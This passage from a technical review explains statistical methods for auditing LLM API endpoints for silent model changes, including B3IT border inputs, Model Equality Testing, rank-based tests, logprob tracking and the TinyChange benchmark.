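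The expansion also describes the true distributions, not estimates from a few answers. The upward bias of an estimated KL can hide a much smaller DᵀFD, and two divergences computed from the same sparse counts may disagree even when their true values would agree. So the choice of test score can still matter for small samples.

### How many answers a small change takes

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., ICML 2026) works out how well a checker who sees only sampled tokens can detect a small change to a model. Given enough answers, the checker can easily detect any fixed change to the output distribution, but for any fixed number of answers, some changes are too small to detect. The paper therefore studies changes that shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of answers n grows, a setting statisticians call local asymptotic normality. In this setting,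 the score of the best possible test follows a bell curve, and tampering moves the centre of the curve without changing its width.

The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is √n times the length of the weight change times a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), whose square is

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=h^{\top}\!\left(J^{\top}C^{-1}J\right)h$$

Here h is the direction of the weight change, scaled to length one. The Jacobian J lists how fast each token's probability changes with each weight, so Jh is the signal. C is the covariance matrix of one sampled token and represents the noise. It is also the inverse of the Fisher information of the token probabilities. J and C both leave out one token, whose probability follows from the rest. Chauvin and colleagues write F for C, so their JᵀF⁻¹J is the matrix that the expansion above calls F. For a weight change D of length ε, DᵀFD equals ε²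 times SNR².

If the checker allows a false-alarm rate of 5%, the miss rate of the best test approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(1.645-\sqrt{n\,D^{\top}FD}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When n·DᵀFD is 1, the checker misses 74% of changes. To bring the miss rate down to 5% as well, n·DᵀFD has to reach 10.8, so the number of answers needed is about 10.8/DᵀFD. This fits the earlier rule based on squared Hellinger distance. Since h² is about DᵀFD/8, the product n·h² comes to 1.35, against 1.4 and 1.5 for changes A and B.

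Because DᵀFD is quadratic in the weight change D, halving the change quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. If one modification changes the weights 1/3,000 as much as another, and a prompt is equally sensitive to both directions of change, the smaller one takes about nine million times as many answers to detect. No choice of divergence can make up for that, so the checker has to find prompts and settings with a larger DᵀFD.

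### What the prompt and the temperature contribute

For a language model, Chauvin and colleagues reduce the signal-to-noise formula to something much simpler. A weight change shifts each token's logit by some amount Δz. The log-probability of a token then changes by the difference between its own shift and the average shift, divided by the temperature T. Averaging the square of this gives

$$D^{\top}FD\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_P(\Delta z)}{T^2}$$

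where the variance weights each token's shift by the token's probability. If tampering raises all logits equally, the variance is zero and the output distribution stays the same. Shifts in improbable tokens barely count either, unless they are very large.

In the three-token example from the introduction, with logits 2, 1 and 0, fine-tuning lowered the first logit by 0.1. The first token has a probability of 66.5%, so the variance is 0.01 × 0.665 × 0.335 = 0.0022, and detecting the change at temperature 1 takes about 4,900 answers. If the first token had a probability of 99%, the same shift would take about 109,000 answers. At 50%, it would take about 4,300, which is the minimum for this shift at this temperature. Prompts that split the probability between tokens therefore need far fewer answers than prompts with one near-certain token, but at temperature 1 even an ideal prompt needs thousands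 of answers to reveal a logit shift of 0.1.

Lowering the temperature has two opposite effects. The factor 1/T² grows, but the distribution also concentrates on the most likely tokens, which reduces the variance. Chauvin and colleagues prove that one effect or the other wins completely as the temperature approaches zero, and they call the result a phase transition:

- If a single token has the highest logit, SNR² falls to zero. The other tokens' probabilities shrink exponentially in 1/T, much faster than 1/T² can grow, and small changes become undetectable.
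- If two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, SNR² grows without limit. The probability stays evenly divided among the tied tokens, so the variance approaches a fixed value while 1/T² keeps rising.

The result for ties holds only if the weight change shifts the tied logits by different amounts. A random change will almost certainly do this, because each token has its own weights in the network's last layer. However, someone could design a change for a particular prompt that shifts the tied logits equally.

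Two prompts, each with two possible tokens, show how large the effect is. The leading logit is ahead by 0.02 on the first prompt, which is nearly a tie, and by 1 on the second. Tampering lowers the leading logit by 0.04 on both prompts. The table gives the leading token's probability before and after tampering, and the number of answers needed to keep both error rates at 5% or less.

| Temperature | Near tie | Answers needed | Clear leader | Answers needed |
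|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% → 49.5% | 27,000 | 73.1% → 72.3% | 34,000 |
| 0.1 | 55.0% → 45.0% | 270 | 99.995% → 99.993% | 1.2 million |
| 0.01 | 88.1% → 11.9% | 3 | 100% → 100% | over 10⁴² |

At temperature 1, the two prompts are almost equally good for detecting the change. At temperature 0.01, three answers to the prompt with a near tie are enough to detect it, but in practice no number of answers to the prompt with a clear leader is enough.

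A near tie only helps detect changes that are large enough relative to the lead. If tampering had lowered the leading logit by 0.01, leaving it still ahead by 0.01, its probability at temperature 0.01 would have fallen from 88.1% to 73.1%, which a checker can detect by sampling repeatedly. At temperature 0.001, it would have fallen from almost 100% to 99.995%, which is much harder to detect. Only an exact tie keeps getting more sensitive as the temperature approaches zero.

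### The B3IT procedure

Chauvin and colleagues call prompts with such ties border inputs and build a detection method around them, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). The method needs no weights or logprobs, and it reads only the first token of each answer. It works as follows:

1. Make a list of very short candidate prompts, ideally one token long, since providers charge by the token.
2. Send each candidate three times at the lowest temperature the service allows, usually zero. Keep it as a border input if the answers begin with more than one distinct token. Stop after finding enough of them; the experiments used five.
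3. Send each border input 50 times and record the first tokens. These records are the reference.
4. To check the model later, send each border input three more times.
5. Compare the new tokens with the reference, either by checking whether the same set of tokens appears (its support) or by computing the TV between the two sets of frequencies and averaging it over the prompts.

The checker tries random prompts until it finds some that produce inconsistent outputs, whereas some white-box methods search using gradient-based optimisation. On the logprob study's benchmark of small modifications, this approach was nearly as accurate as tracking logprobs directly.

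Step 2 draws three samples per prompt to keep the expected number of queries low. A prompt split evenly between two tokens produces both within two draws half the time, and within three draws three quarters of the time. Extra draws catch more ties but also use more queries on prompts without one. If a fraction f of candidates are border inputs, finding one takes an average of 4/f queries with two draws and 4/f − 2/3 with three, provided the checker stops as soon as the tokens differ. For f = 1%, these come to 400 and 399.3, so three draws are barely better than two. Four draws would take 456 queries, and they need fewer queries than three only if more than three quarters of candidates are border inputs. A prompt that gives its second token 10% of the time passes the three-draw test only 27% of the time, so the search tends to select prompts that are close to evenly split.

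### Error rates with two tied tokens

Comparing supports gives simple error bounds. If k tokens tie and the model has not changed, a false alarm requires at least one of the tied tokens to be missing from either the reference or the new sample. With n₁ reference samples and n₂ detection samples, the false-alarm rate is at most

$$k\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^{n_1}+k\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^{n_2}$$

With two tied tokens and 50 reference samples, the reference contributes a negligible amount to the false-alarm rate. Three detection samples give a rate of 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, which is the chance that three fair coin flips all come out the same. Eight samples lower it to 0.8%. With three tied tokens, three samples must include all three tokens to match the reference, so the false-alarm rate is 78%. Keeping it under 1% then takes 15 samples.

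Misses are much less of a problem if tampering breaks the tie. The changed model produces only one of the two tokens, so the comparison misses the change only if the other token never appeared in the 50 reference samples, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. Chauvin and colleagues also prove that when a change leaves only one of two tied tokens, no test with n detection samples can have two error rates that sum to less than 2^−(n+1). B3IT's sum is about four times this limit, so a better test could save at most two samples per prompt.

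A false-alarm rate of 25% is too high for a service that is checked every hour. Adding prompts but still raising an alarm at any mismatch would make it worse, since five prompts with three samples each would trigger a false alarm 76% of the time. Averaging TV over the prompts solves this. If a prompt's reference is evenly split, three identical tokens have a TV of 0.5 from it, and a two-to-one split has a TV of 0.17. An alarm at an average of 0.5 then requires three identical tokens on each of the five prompts, which happens by chance about once in 1,000 checks. Lowering the threshold to 0.43 means the check can still detect tampering that leaves one of the five ties intact, but it raises the false-alarm rate to 1.6%.

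Using a single prompt for all 15 queries would produce even fewer false alarms, but every query would test the same tie. If a weight change moved both tied logits by nearly the same amount, the checker would miss it however often they repeated the prompt. Different prompts respond to different directions of change, and when the answers are independent, the prompts' values of DᵀFD add up. In the experiments, ten samples from each of five prompts detected changes better than 50 samples from one prompt. Chauvin and colleagues chose five prompts with three samples each as a compromise between accuracy and cost.

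### Why exact ties occur

Computers round logits, so two that would otherwise differ slightly can come out exactly equal. Many servers use a number format called bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the available values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) measured the gap between the two highest logits at 18,689 positions in text written by Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and the gap was exactly zero at 1.5% of them. Chauvin and colleagues found a similar share of border inputs in the benchmark models they searched, between 105 and 1,182 of the 20,000 candidate prompts per model (0.5% to 5.9%).

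At temperature zero, a server that always breaks rounded ties the same way returns the same token each time, so a tie alone can't make its answers vary. When Khan and R reran their model in the same way on 60 prompts, every output was identical. But when they processed prompts in batches of four, 69% of 150 outputs differed somewhere in the first 128 tokens. Changing the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. The gap at the point where two outputs first diverged was never more than 0.375, and in 39% of cases it was exactly zero. On a public service, the batch size depends on how many people are using it. The company Thinking Machines Lab, in a passage quoted by Willison, identifies this varying load as the main reason nearly all language-model services give inconsistent answers.

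The randomness that B3IT relies on at temperature zero therefore comes largely from other customers' traffic. The error bounds assume independent draws split evenly among the tied tokens, but queries sent moments apart may share similar server conditions, and rounding noise can make one token more likely than another. It is therefore better to record 50 reference samples, spread over time, than to assume an even split. Rounding noise also limits how sensitive a border input can be. If the noise moves the gap between two logits by about a tenth from one request to the next, a weight change that moves it by a thousandth will hardly alter how often each token is chosen, even though the theorem for exact ties sets no lower limit on the size of a detectable change.

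Greater numerical precision would make border inputs rarer. Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that the disturbance from batching was 8 times as large in bfloat16 as in the 16-bit format float16, and 8,192 times as large in float16 as in 32-bit arithmetic. These ratios are what the number of binary digits each format keeps would predict. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) recommends 32-bit arithmetic to researchers who want reproducible results. If a provider followed this advice, its customers would get more consistent outputs, but B3IT would have fewer prompts to use.

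Because of the same sensitivity, the output for a border input can change even when the weights have not. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) explains that when the gap is small, the choice of token can depend on the number format, the type of GPU and the number of GPUs that share the model. Moving a model to new hardware could therefore change the chosen token as easily as fine-tuning could.

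### How many live services have border inputs

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints from OpenRouter, covering 78 models and 34 providers. With 1,000 one-token prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 95 endpoints (73%). Doubling the number of prompts raised this to 99 (76%). The count rose to 102 (78%) when they included models that must write out some reasoning before answering, which makes each query more expensive. B3IT normally uses five border inputs, and between 66% and 69% of endpoints had that many.

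Whether a search for border inputs succeeds depends on the host as well as the model. The researchers found none in 6,000 requests to DeepSeek's own endpoint for DeepSeek-V3.2, but at least 20 on each of four other hosts of the same model. In an earlier search of 93 endpoints, they found 50 border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic and none in nearly 15,000 requests through Amazon's Bedrock. If a host's computations always round the same way, a search would find no border inputs there, because ties would never show up as varying answers.

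Where the ties occur depends partly on the weights. If a prompt was a border input on one endpoint, its odds of being one on another endpoint with the same model were 2.4 times those of other prompts. For endpoints with different models, the odds ratio was 1.07, which is close to no relationship. A checker therefore can't reuse one model's border inputs for another and has to run a new search for each endpoint.

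As the temperature approaches zero, the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit, but many endpoints depart from that limit at exactly zero. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, calls this an open puzzle and doubts that special handling of temperature zero can explain such a large jump. Tie-breaking might contribute. At a tiny positive temperature, a server chooses at random between two equal logits, while at zero it may always take whichever comes first in the vocabulary. If so, a checker would find more border inputs at a very low temperature than at zero. Chauvin and colleagues did find more at higher temperatures, but warn that higher temperatures are less selective, because more prompts produce varying outputs even without a tie.

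The 131 endpoints were also mostly inexpensive. The researchers took the two cheapest for each model and each provider, and dropped any that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, which excludes many of the most capable models. Two of the endpoints they tried, both on Bedrock, hid the model's reasoning, so customers could not see the first token it generated and the researchers could not use the method. The method would not work on expensive models that hide their reasoning either.

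## Tests on sampled answers and how they compare

B3IT uses only the first token of each answer, on prompts where the most likely tokens are tied. The other main tests collect answers or logprobs from the suspect service on more ordinary prompts and compare them with the original model's. The earlier calculations of how many answers are needed to detect a change assumed that the checker knows both output distributions and what the tampering did. In practice, the checker has only samples from the suspect service and has to detect any kind of difference.

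### Why estimating KL fails

Sampling answers from both models to estimate the KL divergence, and raising an alarm if it is high, doesn't work when the vocabulary is large. The counts are sparse, so the estimate is either infinite or depends on an arbitrary choice of smoothing, as described earlier.

*Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) proves that no estimator based on samples converges to the true KL divergence for every pair of distributions. This is because a token with a tiny probability under one model can contribute heavily to the KL, and the number of samples needed to measure that probability grows without limit as it shrinks. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) shows that the worst-case squared error is infinite even with only two possible outcomes.

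Estimation becomes possible if no token is more than u times as likely under the first model as under the second. With a vocabulary of S tokens, the checker then needs more than about S/ln S samples from the first model and uS/ln S from the second. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so if u = 10, estimation for only the first token of the answers to one prompt requires more than about 11,000 samples from the first model and 109,000 from the second, up to a constant factor.

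### How the number of outcomes affects the cost

Detecting a difference takes fewer samples than measuring its KL. Statisticians distinguish two versions of the problem. In identity testing, the checker knows the original's probabilities exactly and samples only from the suspect. In closeness testing, the checker has samples from both. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017), in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, collect the known results for both. If there are m possible outcomes and the checker wants to detect any change with a total variation distance (TV) of at least d, the number of samples grows as

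$$\text{identity: }\frac{\sqrt m}{d^2}\qquad\qquad \text{closeness: }\max\left(\frac{\sqrt m}{d^2},\ \frac{m^{2/3}}{d^{4/3}}\right)$$

For d = 0.1 and 100 possible answers, both formulas give 1,000 samples. For the first token of an answer, which can be any token in Llama 3's vocabulary, they give about 36,000 and 55,000. A 50-token answer has more than 10²⁵⁰ possible values, so no checker could collect enough samples to test for every possible change to whole answers. These are worst-case figures, and real models concentrate their probability on far fewer tokens, but a test that needs a practical number of samples still has to give up some generality.

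The number of samples needed also depends on the choice of distance. No number is enough to guarantee detecting every change with a given KL or chi-squared, for the same reason that KL is impossible to estimate. Detecting a change with an L2 distance of d, whose square is the MMD with a one-hot kernel, takes about 1/d² samples regardless of the number of outcomes. But this guarantee is weak when answers are spread over many texts, because even a large change can then have a small L2 distance. If two models each spread their answers evenly over 10,000 texts and have no text in common, their TV is 1 but their L2 distance is only 0.014.

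A checker also needs more samples if it is to accept a suspect whose distribution is close to the original in TV but not identical. For a fixed d, the number of samples then grows as m/ln m, which is almost in proportion to m, instead of as the square root of m. For Llama 3's vocabulary, that is about 11,000 instead of 358, before constant factors.

### Permutation tests

A checker who does not try to estimate a true divergence can use any score that tends to grow when two samples differ. The threshold then has to reflect how high the score gets when nothing has changed. A permutation test works this out from the samples themselves:

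1. Compute the score for the original's answers against the suspect's.
2. Pool all the answers, shuffle them and split them into two groups of the same sizes as before.
3. Compute the score for the shuffled groups, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Find the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real split. This share is the p-value, and the checker raises an alarm if it is below the chosen false-alarm rate.

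If the model has not changed and the answers are independent, the labels "original" and "suspect" are interchangeable, so the real split is equivalent to a random shuffle. Its score therefore falls among the top 5% of scores at most 5% of the time. This is true for any choice of score and any output distribution.

Suppose a checker records a token's logprob four times from the original model (−1.02, −1.00, −0.99, −1.01) and four times from the suspect model (−1.05, −1.04, −1.06, −1.03). The averages differ by 0.04. There are 70 ways to split eight numbers into two groups of four, and only the real split and its mirror image give a gap that large, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. With three numbers on each side there would be only 20 splits, and the p-value could never fall below 10%. With ten on each side there would be 184,756 splits, so the p-value could fall much lower.

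A checker who can sample freely from the original model can instead repeatedly draw two fresh samples from it and record the score each time. Gao and colleagues did this in their main experiments and found that shuffling gave similar power. Both approaches assume that unchanged models produce interchangeable samples, which may not hold if the serving software changed between the two collections.

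### Model Equality Testing: comparing whole answers

Model Equality Testing applies the MMD to complete answers. In the standard set-up, the checker sends 25 prompts, each with a Wikipedia fragment for the model to continue, and collects ten 50-token continuations per prompt from the suspect at temperature 1 and the same number from a trusted copy. The score is the squared MMD with the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token.

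For example, suppose the original's two answers are "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the suspect's are "a cat sat" and "a dog sat". The two answers within each group match in two positions. The four pairs across the groups match in two, one, one and zero positions, an average of one. The score is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If the two groups came from the same model, the score would average zero.

The test needs only text from the suspect and original models, and it takes 250 requests to the suspect. At a 5% false-alarm rate, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to its outputs). Power varied widely between models. The test caught 4-bit quantization every time in Llama-3.1 8B but only 12% of the time in Gemma-2 9B. For 8-bit quantization, power ranged from 100% for Llama-3 70B to 6% for Gemma-2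 9B, about the same as the false-alarm rate. Fine-tuning Llama-3 8B for 42 steps was enough to raise power above 50%, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine, so an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from both. The score also measures how far an endpoint deviates. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

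The kernel compares answers position by position, so it is sensitive to shifts in the text. One endpoint dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character, and the test flagged it 100% of the time. Restoring the space reduced the rate to 21%.

### The rank-based uniformity test: one request per prompt

Repeating 25 prompts ten times each makes a test easy for a provider to recognise. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt only once:

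1. Send 100 ordinary user prompts to the suspect and collect one answer of up to 30 tokens to each.
2. Have a local copy of the original answer every prompt 100 times.
3. Score each answer by its average log-rank. At every position, the local copy ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer used. An answer made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero.
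4. Find where the suspect's score falls among the 100 local scores for that prompt. If it beats 37 and ties with four, its position is a random number between 0.37 and 0.41.
5. Test whether the 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the models are the same.

For the last step the researchers use the Cramér–von Mises statistic, where rₖ is the k-th smallest of n positions:

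$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_k-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

With three prompts, positions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are nearly evenly spread and give 0.04. Positions of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.41, which would suggest that the suspect picks unlikely tokens more often than the original does.

The test needs only text from the suspect model, but computing ranks requires the original's weights, so it works only for open models or for an owner checking a host. It can also miss some tampering because it pools ranks from different prompts. If tampering makes answers more typical on half the prompts and less typical on the other half by the same amount, the pooled ranks can still be evenly spread. The MMD squares the difference for each prompt before averaging, so opposite shifts do not cancel.

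### Logprob tracking: ten requests for one token

Logprob tracking requires grey-box access. The checker sends a single short prompt, such as the letter "x", and asks for one token of output along with the logprobs of the most likely tokens, usually 5 to 20 of them. After ten requests to each model, the checker averages each token's logprob and computes

$$S=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\right|$$

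where k is the number of different tokens that appeared in any response, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average logprobs of token i from the original and the suspect. If a token is missing from a response, the checker fills in the lowest logprob in that response. A permutation test supplies the threshold. The original's logprobs can come from the same service at an earlier date, so the checker doesn't need the weights.

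The three-token example from the introduction shows why this takes so few requests. Lowering the first logit by 0.1 lowers the first token's logprob by 0.035 and raises the other two by 0.065. Suppose each logprob varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two averages of ten requests each then has a standard error of 0.009, so the shifts are four to seven times the standard error. A checker who saw only sampled tokens at temperature 1 would need about 4,900 answers. The score also gives every listed token equal weight, so a shift in a token that the server almost never picks counts as much as a shift in the most likely one.

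Chauvin and colleagues used the method to monitor 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. They flagged a change only when the average gap exceeded 1.0, which corresponds to token probabilities changing by a factor of about 2.7. That threshold is about 18 times the average shift in the three-token example, so it could easily have missed small fine-tuning runs. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change. They later monitored 53 endpoints with B3IT for 23 days and detected eight changes. One was confirmed, because it matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion weights.

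### One-word answers and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Another way to avoid an enormous number of outcomes is to ask questions with few possible answers. Bruckner asked 165 models for a random number, a favourite colour, a coin flip and seven similar things, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, making 40 prompts. Models are poor at choosing randomly, and on the typical prompt a model gave its most common answer 71% of the time. To compare two models, the checker counts each model's answers, computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) between the two sets of frequencies for each prompt, and averages over the prompts.

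To measure accuracy, Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves of about 15 per prompt, then computed JS between halves from the same model, to represent no change, and between halves from different models, to represent a replacement. The typical distance in base-2 units was 0.140 for the same model and 0.463 for different models. With all 40 prompts, the AUC was 0.971 and the equal error rate, where false alarms and missed replacements are equally frequent, was 7.3%. The equal error rate was 10.6% with eight prompts, or about 120 requests, and 23.3% with a single prompt.

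These results cover replacement by another model. Bruckner did not run controlled tests on fine-tuned or quantized copies, and detecting those would probably require a different threshold. The JS divergence estimated from 15 answers is well above zero even for identical models, and it is higher for models whose answers vary more. A single threshold for all 165 models therefore has to be high enough for the most variable ones. A permutation test on the same counts would set a separate threshold for each model.

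The table compares what each test requires. The last row is B3IT, from the previous section.

| Test | Needed from the suspect | Needed from the original | Requests to the suspect per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | Sampled answers | 250 |
| Rank-based uniformity | Text | Weights | 100 |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | Logprobs from the same prompt | 10 |
| One-word JS | Text | Sampled answers | 120 to 600 |
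| B3IT | First token | 50 first tokens per prompt | 15 |

### Several measures applied to the same answers

Gao and colleagues used the same stored collection of about a million answers to compare five tests, based on the Hamming kernel, the one-hot kernel, a kernel that counts shared substrings, the L1 statistic (an estimate of twice the TV) and a chi-squared statistic. The Hamming test needed the fewest samples to detect every kind of change except rounding from 32 to 16 bits. On that change, the other tests reached full power given enough samples, while the Hamming test's power rose slowly.

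The gaps between kernels were large. For Llama-3 8B, with ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the power was:

| Kernel | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Levenshtein (based on the number of edits between two answers) | 14% | 15% | 16% |
| One-hot | 4% | 5% | 4% |

The one-hot kernel, L1 and chi-squared all depend on repeated answers. If every answer in both samples is unique, shuffling the labels leaves the L1 statistic at exactly 2, the chi-squared statistic at exactly 0 and the one-hot score unchanged, so a permutation test can't detect a difference. JS would fail in the same way, since it would always equal its maximum. With answers of one to five tokens, repeats are common and the classical statistics worked reasonably well, but their power fell sharply as answers grew longer. The one-hot kernel also did better on programming tasks, probably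 because the model repeats itself more often there. It detected 4-bit quantization on those tasks 77% of the time.

The same study includes something close to a test of KL. The researchers gave the checker the original model's probability for each answer it saw and tried several statistics that use this extra information. One was the likelihood ratio, which is proportional to an estimate of the KL from the suspect to the original. It and a version of L1 performed worst, and versions of chi-squared and L2 performed best. Unique answers again explain the weakness. If all N answers are different, each has an observed frequency of 1/N, and the estimated KL becomes

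$$-\ln N-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where pᵢ is the original's probability for the i-th prompt and answer. Apart from a constant, this is just how improbable the answers are on average under the original. It cannot detect a change that replaces some answers with others that are equally probable.

The choice of measure matters a great deal for long answers, even though the divergences agree on small changes to the true distributions. When 250 answers are drawn from an extremely large set of possible answers, a measure's performance depends mainly on whether it can find similarities between answers that are not identical. None of the studies discussed here includes JS or squared Hellinger distance in such a comparison, and none repeats the comparison at low temperature.

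### The TinyChange benchmark

The most systematic comparison of complete methods uses TinyChange, a benchmark that Chauvin and colleagues built to measure how small a change each method can detect. It produces 58 modified versions of a model, with the size of the change doubling from one level to the next:

| Modification | Range | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 to 512 steps, one training example each | 10 |
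| LoRA fine-tuning | 1 to 512 steps | 10 |
| Pruning the smallest weights | 1/1,024 of weights to all of them | 11 |
| Pruning random weights | 1/1,024 of weights to all of them | 11 |
| Random noise added to every weight | Standard deviation from 1/32,768 to 1 | 16 |

The researchers applied TinyChange to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. For each method, they ran 1,000 tests of the original model against itself and 1,000 against each modified version, with ten samples per prompt on each side. They processed the logprob prompts in batches with unrelated requests to reproduce the fluctuations of a busy server. Besides logprob tracking and the Hamming MMD, they tested a simple accuracy check on 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models.

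| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Temperature | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | Not relevant | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 0.1 | $332 |
| Hamming MMD | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 1 | $146 |

Logprob tracking is clearly better than the MMD here, but its lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error. The three methods differ more clearly on small changes. In the pruning tests, the MMD reached an AUC of 0.9 only when half the weights were removed. The algebra questions reached it with one weight in 16 removed, and logprob tracking with one in 1,024, the smallest share in the benchmark. The prompt's wording hardly mattered for logprob tracking, since a 33-token prompt improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over the letter "x".

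Chauvin and colleagues later ran a wider version of TinyChange on nine models, with smaller changes and up to 4,096 steps of fine-tuning. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year. The MMD at temperature zero reached only 0.61 at that cost, and 0.88 at $67 a year. After a single step of full fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87. Logprob tracking still did somewhat better overall.

The yearly costs in the two studies cover different amounts of testing, so they can't be compared directly. The token counts in the logprob study imply that $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so gathering a full sample after a change takes ten hours. B3IT's $2.20 pays for a complete test of 15 requests every hour. Collecting ten logprob samples every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, which is similar to B3IT's price. On the same basis, the MMD at temperature 1 would cost about $1,400.

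The average AUC also depends on which changes the benchmark includes. Pruning every weight destroys a model, so any method can detect it, and adding more such versions would raise every method's average. Pruning and noise make up 38 of the 58 versions, although a host is more likely to fine-tune or quantize a model than to add noise to it. TinyChange has no quantized models, backdoors, replacements or altered system prompts. Chauvin and colleagues chose B3IT's settings after seeing results on this benchmark, though they also tried a range of settings for its competitors.

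LoRA was the hardest modification for every method to detect, partly because TinyChange trains it with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which produces extremely small changes. Zhu and colleagues used a rate 100 times as high and trained on 500 examples, and their rank test detected the modification within the first pass through the data. A LoRA run that noticeably changes a model's behaviour may therefore be much easier to detect than the benchmark's LoRA runs.

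### The rank test against MMD and Kolmogorov-Smirnov

Zhu and colleagues compared their rank test with the Hamming MMD and with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Each test could use 100 requests to the suspect at temperature 0.5. The researchers varied the share of requests that went to the changed model from zero to 100%, measured the detection rate at each share, and took the area under the resulting curve. This area is the average detection rate over all shares, not the AUC that TinyChange reports. A test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

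| Change | Rank test | MMD | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |

The rank test did best against all three 4-bit models. None of the tests worked on 8-bit Gemma or Mistral, where the scores were close to what random alarms would give. Gao and colleagues also got weak results for 8-bit Gemma. Cai and colleagues found that classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing could not identify quantized copies, so Zhu and colleagues left that approach out of their comparison. Hidden system prompts that unlock harmful answers were much easier to detect, with scores of 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank test and 0.75 to 0.82 for the MMD.

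The KS test and the rank test used the same log-rank scores, but part of the gap between their results comes from KS's stricter effective threshold rather than the choice of statistic. KS hardly ever raised an alarm on the unchanged model. When the researchers moved the same models to another type of GPU, it did so at most 0.4% of the time, against 6% to 9% for the rank test and 8% to 14% for the MMD. Some prompts naturally produce higher log-ranks than others, and KS is too strict because it pools the scores from all prompts, so this variation counts as noise. The rank test avoids this by comparing each answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

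The comparison with the MMD also mixes several factors. The rank test spread its 100 requests over 100 prompts and compared the answers with 10,000 from the original model. The MMD test used ten prompts ten times each. It also compared characters, whereas the original version of the test compared tokens, and Gao and colleagues had found that comparing characters reduces its power. The results support the rank test as a complete procedure, but they don't show that log-ranks are a better measure than the MMD.

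The TinyChange results have the same problem, because logprob tracking, the algebra questions and the MMD differ in access, prompts, temperature and answer length as well as in how they measure the difference. To separate these factors, an experiment could store answers to a fixed set of prompts at several temperatures, from models changed by different amounts, and apply every measure to the same answers. A method's AUC is also a poor guide to its detection rate at the very low false-alarm rates that hourly monitoring requires.

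### When only some requests reach the changed model

A provider can make all of these tests less effective by sending only a share s of requests to the changed model. If the original has output distribution P and the changed model has R, the checker sees a mixture:

$$Q_s=(1-s)P+sR=P+s(R-P)$$

The relative change in each token's probability is s times what it would be under full replacement. By the expansion in the previous section, for small changes

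$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_s)\approx\frac{s^2}{2}\,\chi^2(R\,\|\,P)$$

If the change is small and only 10% of requests reach the changed model, the KL divergence is about a hundredth of what it would be if all of them did, and the checker needs about 100 times as many answers to detect the change.

The factor of 100 does not apply to every change. The table gives the number of answers a checker who knows P and R needs to keep both error rates at 5% or less. Changes A and B come from the section on divergences. In the last column, the original model picks each of two tokens half the time, while the changed model always picks the first.

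| Share of requests | Change A (common tokens shift) | Change B (a new token appears) | Broken tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 130 | 299 | 5 |
| 10% | 9,300 | 2,995 | 1,080 |
| 1% | 890,000 | 30,000 | 108,000 |

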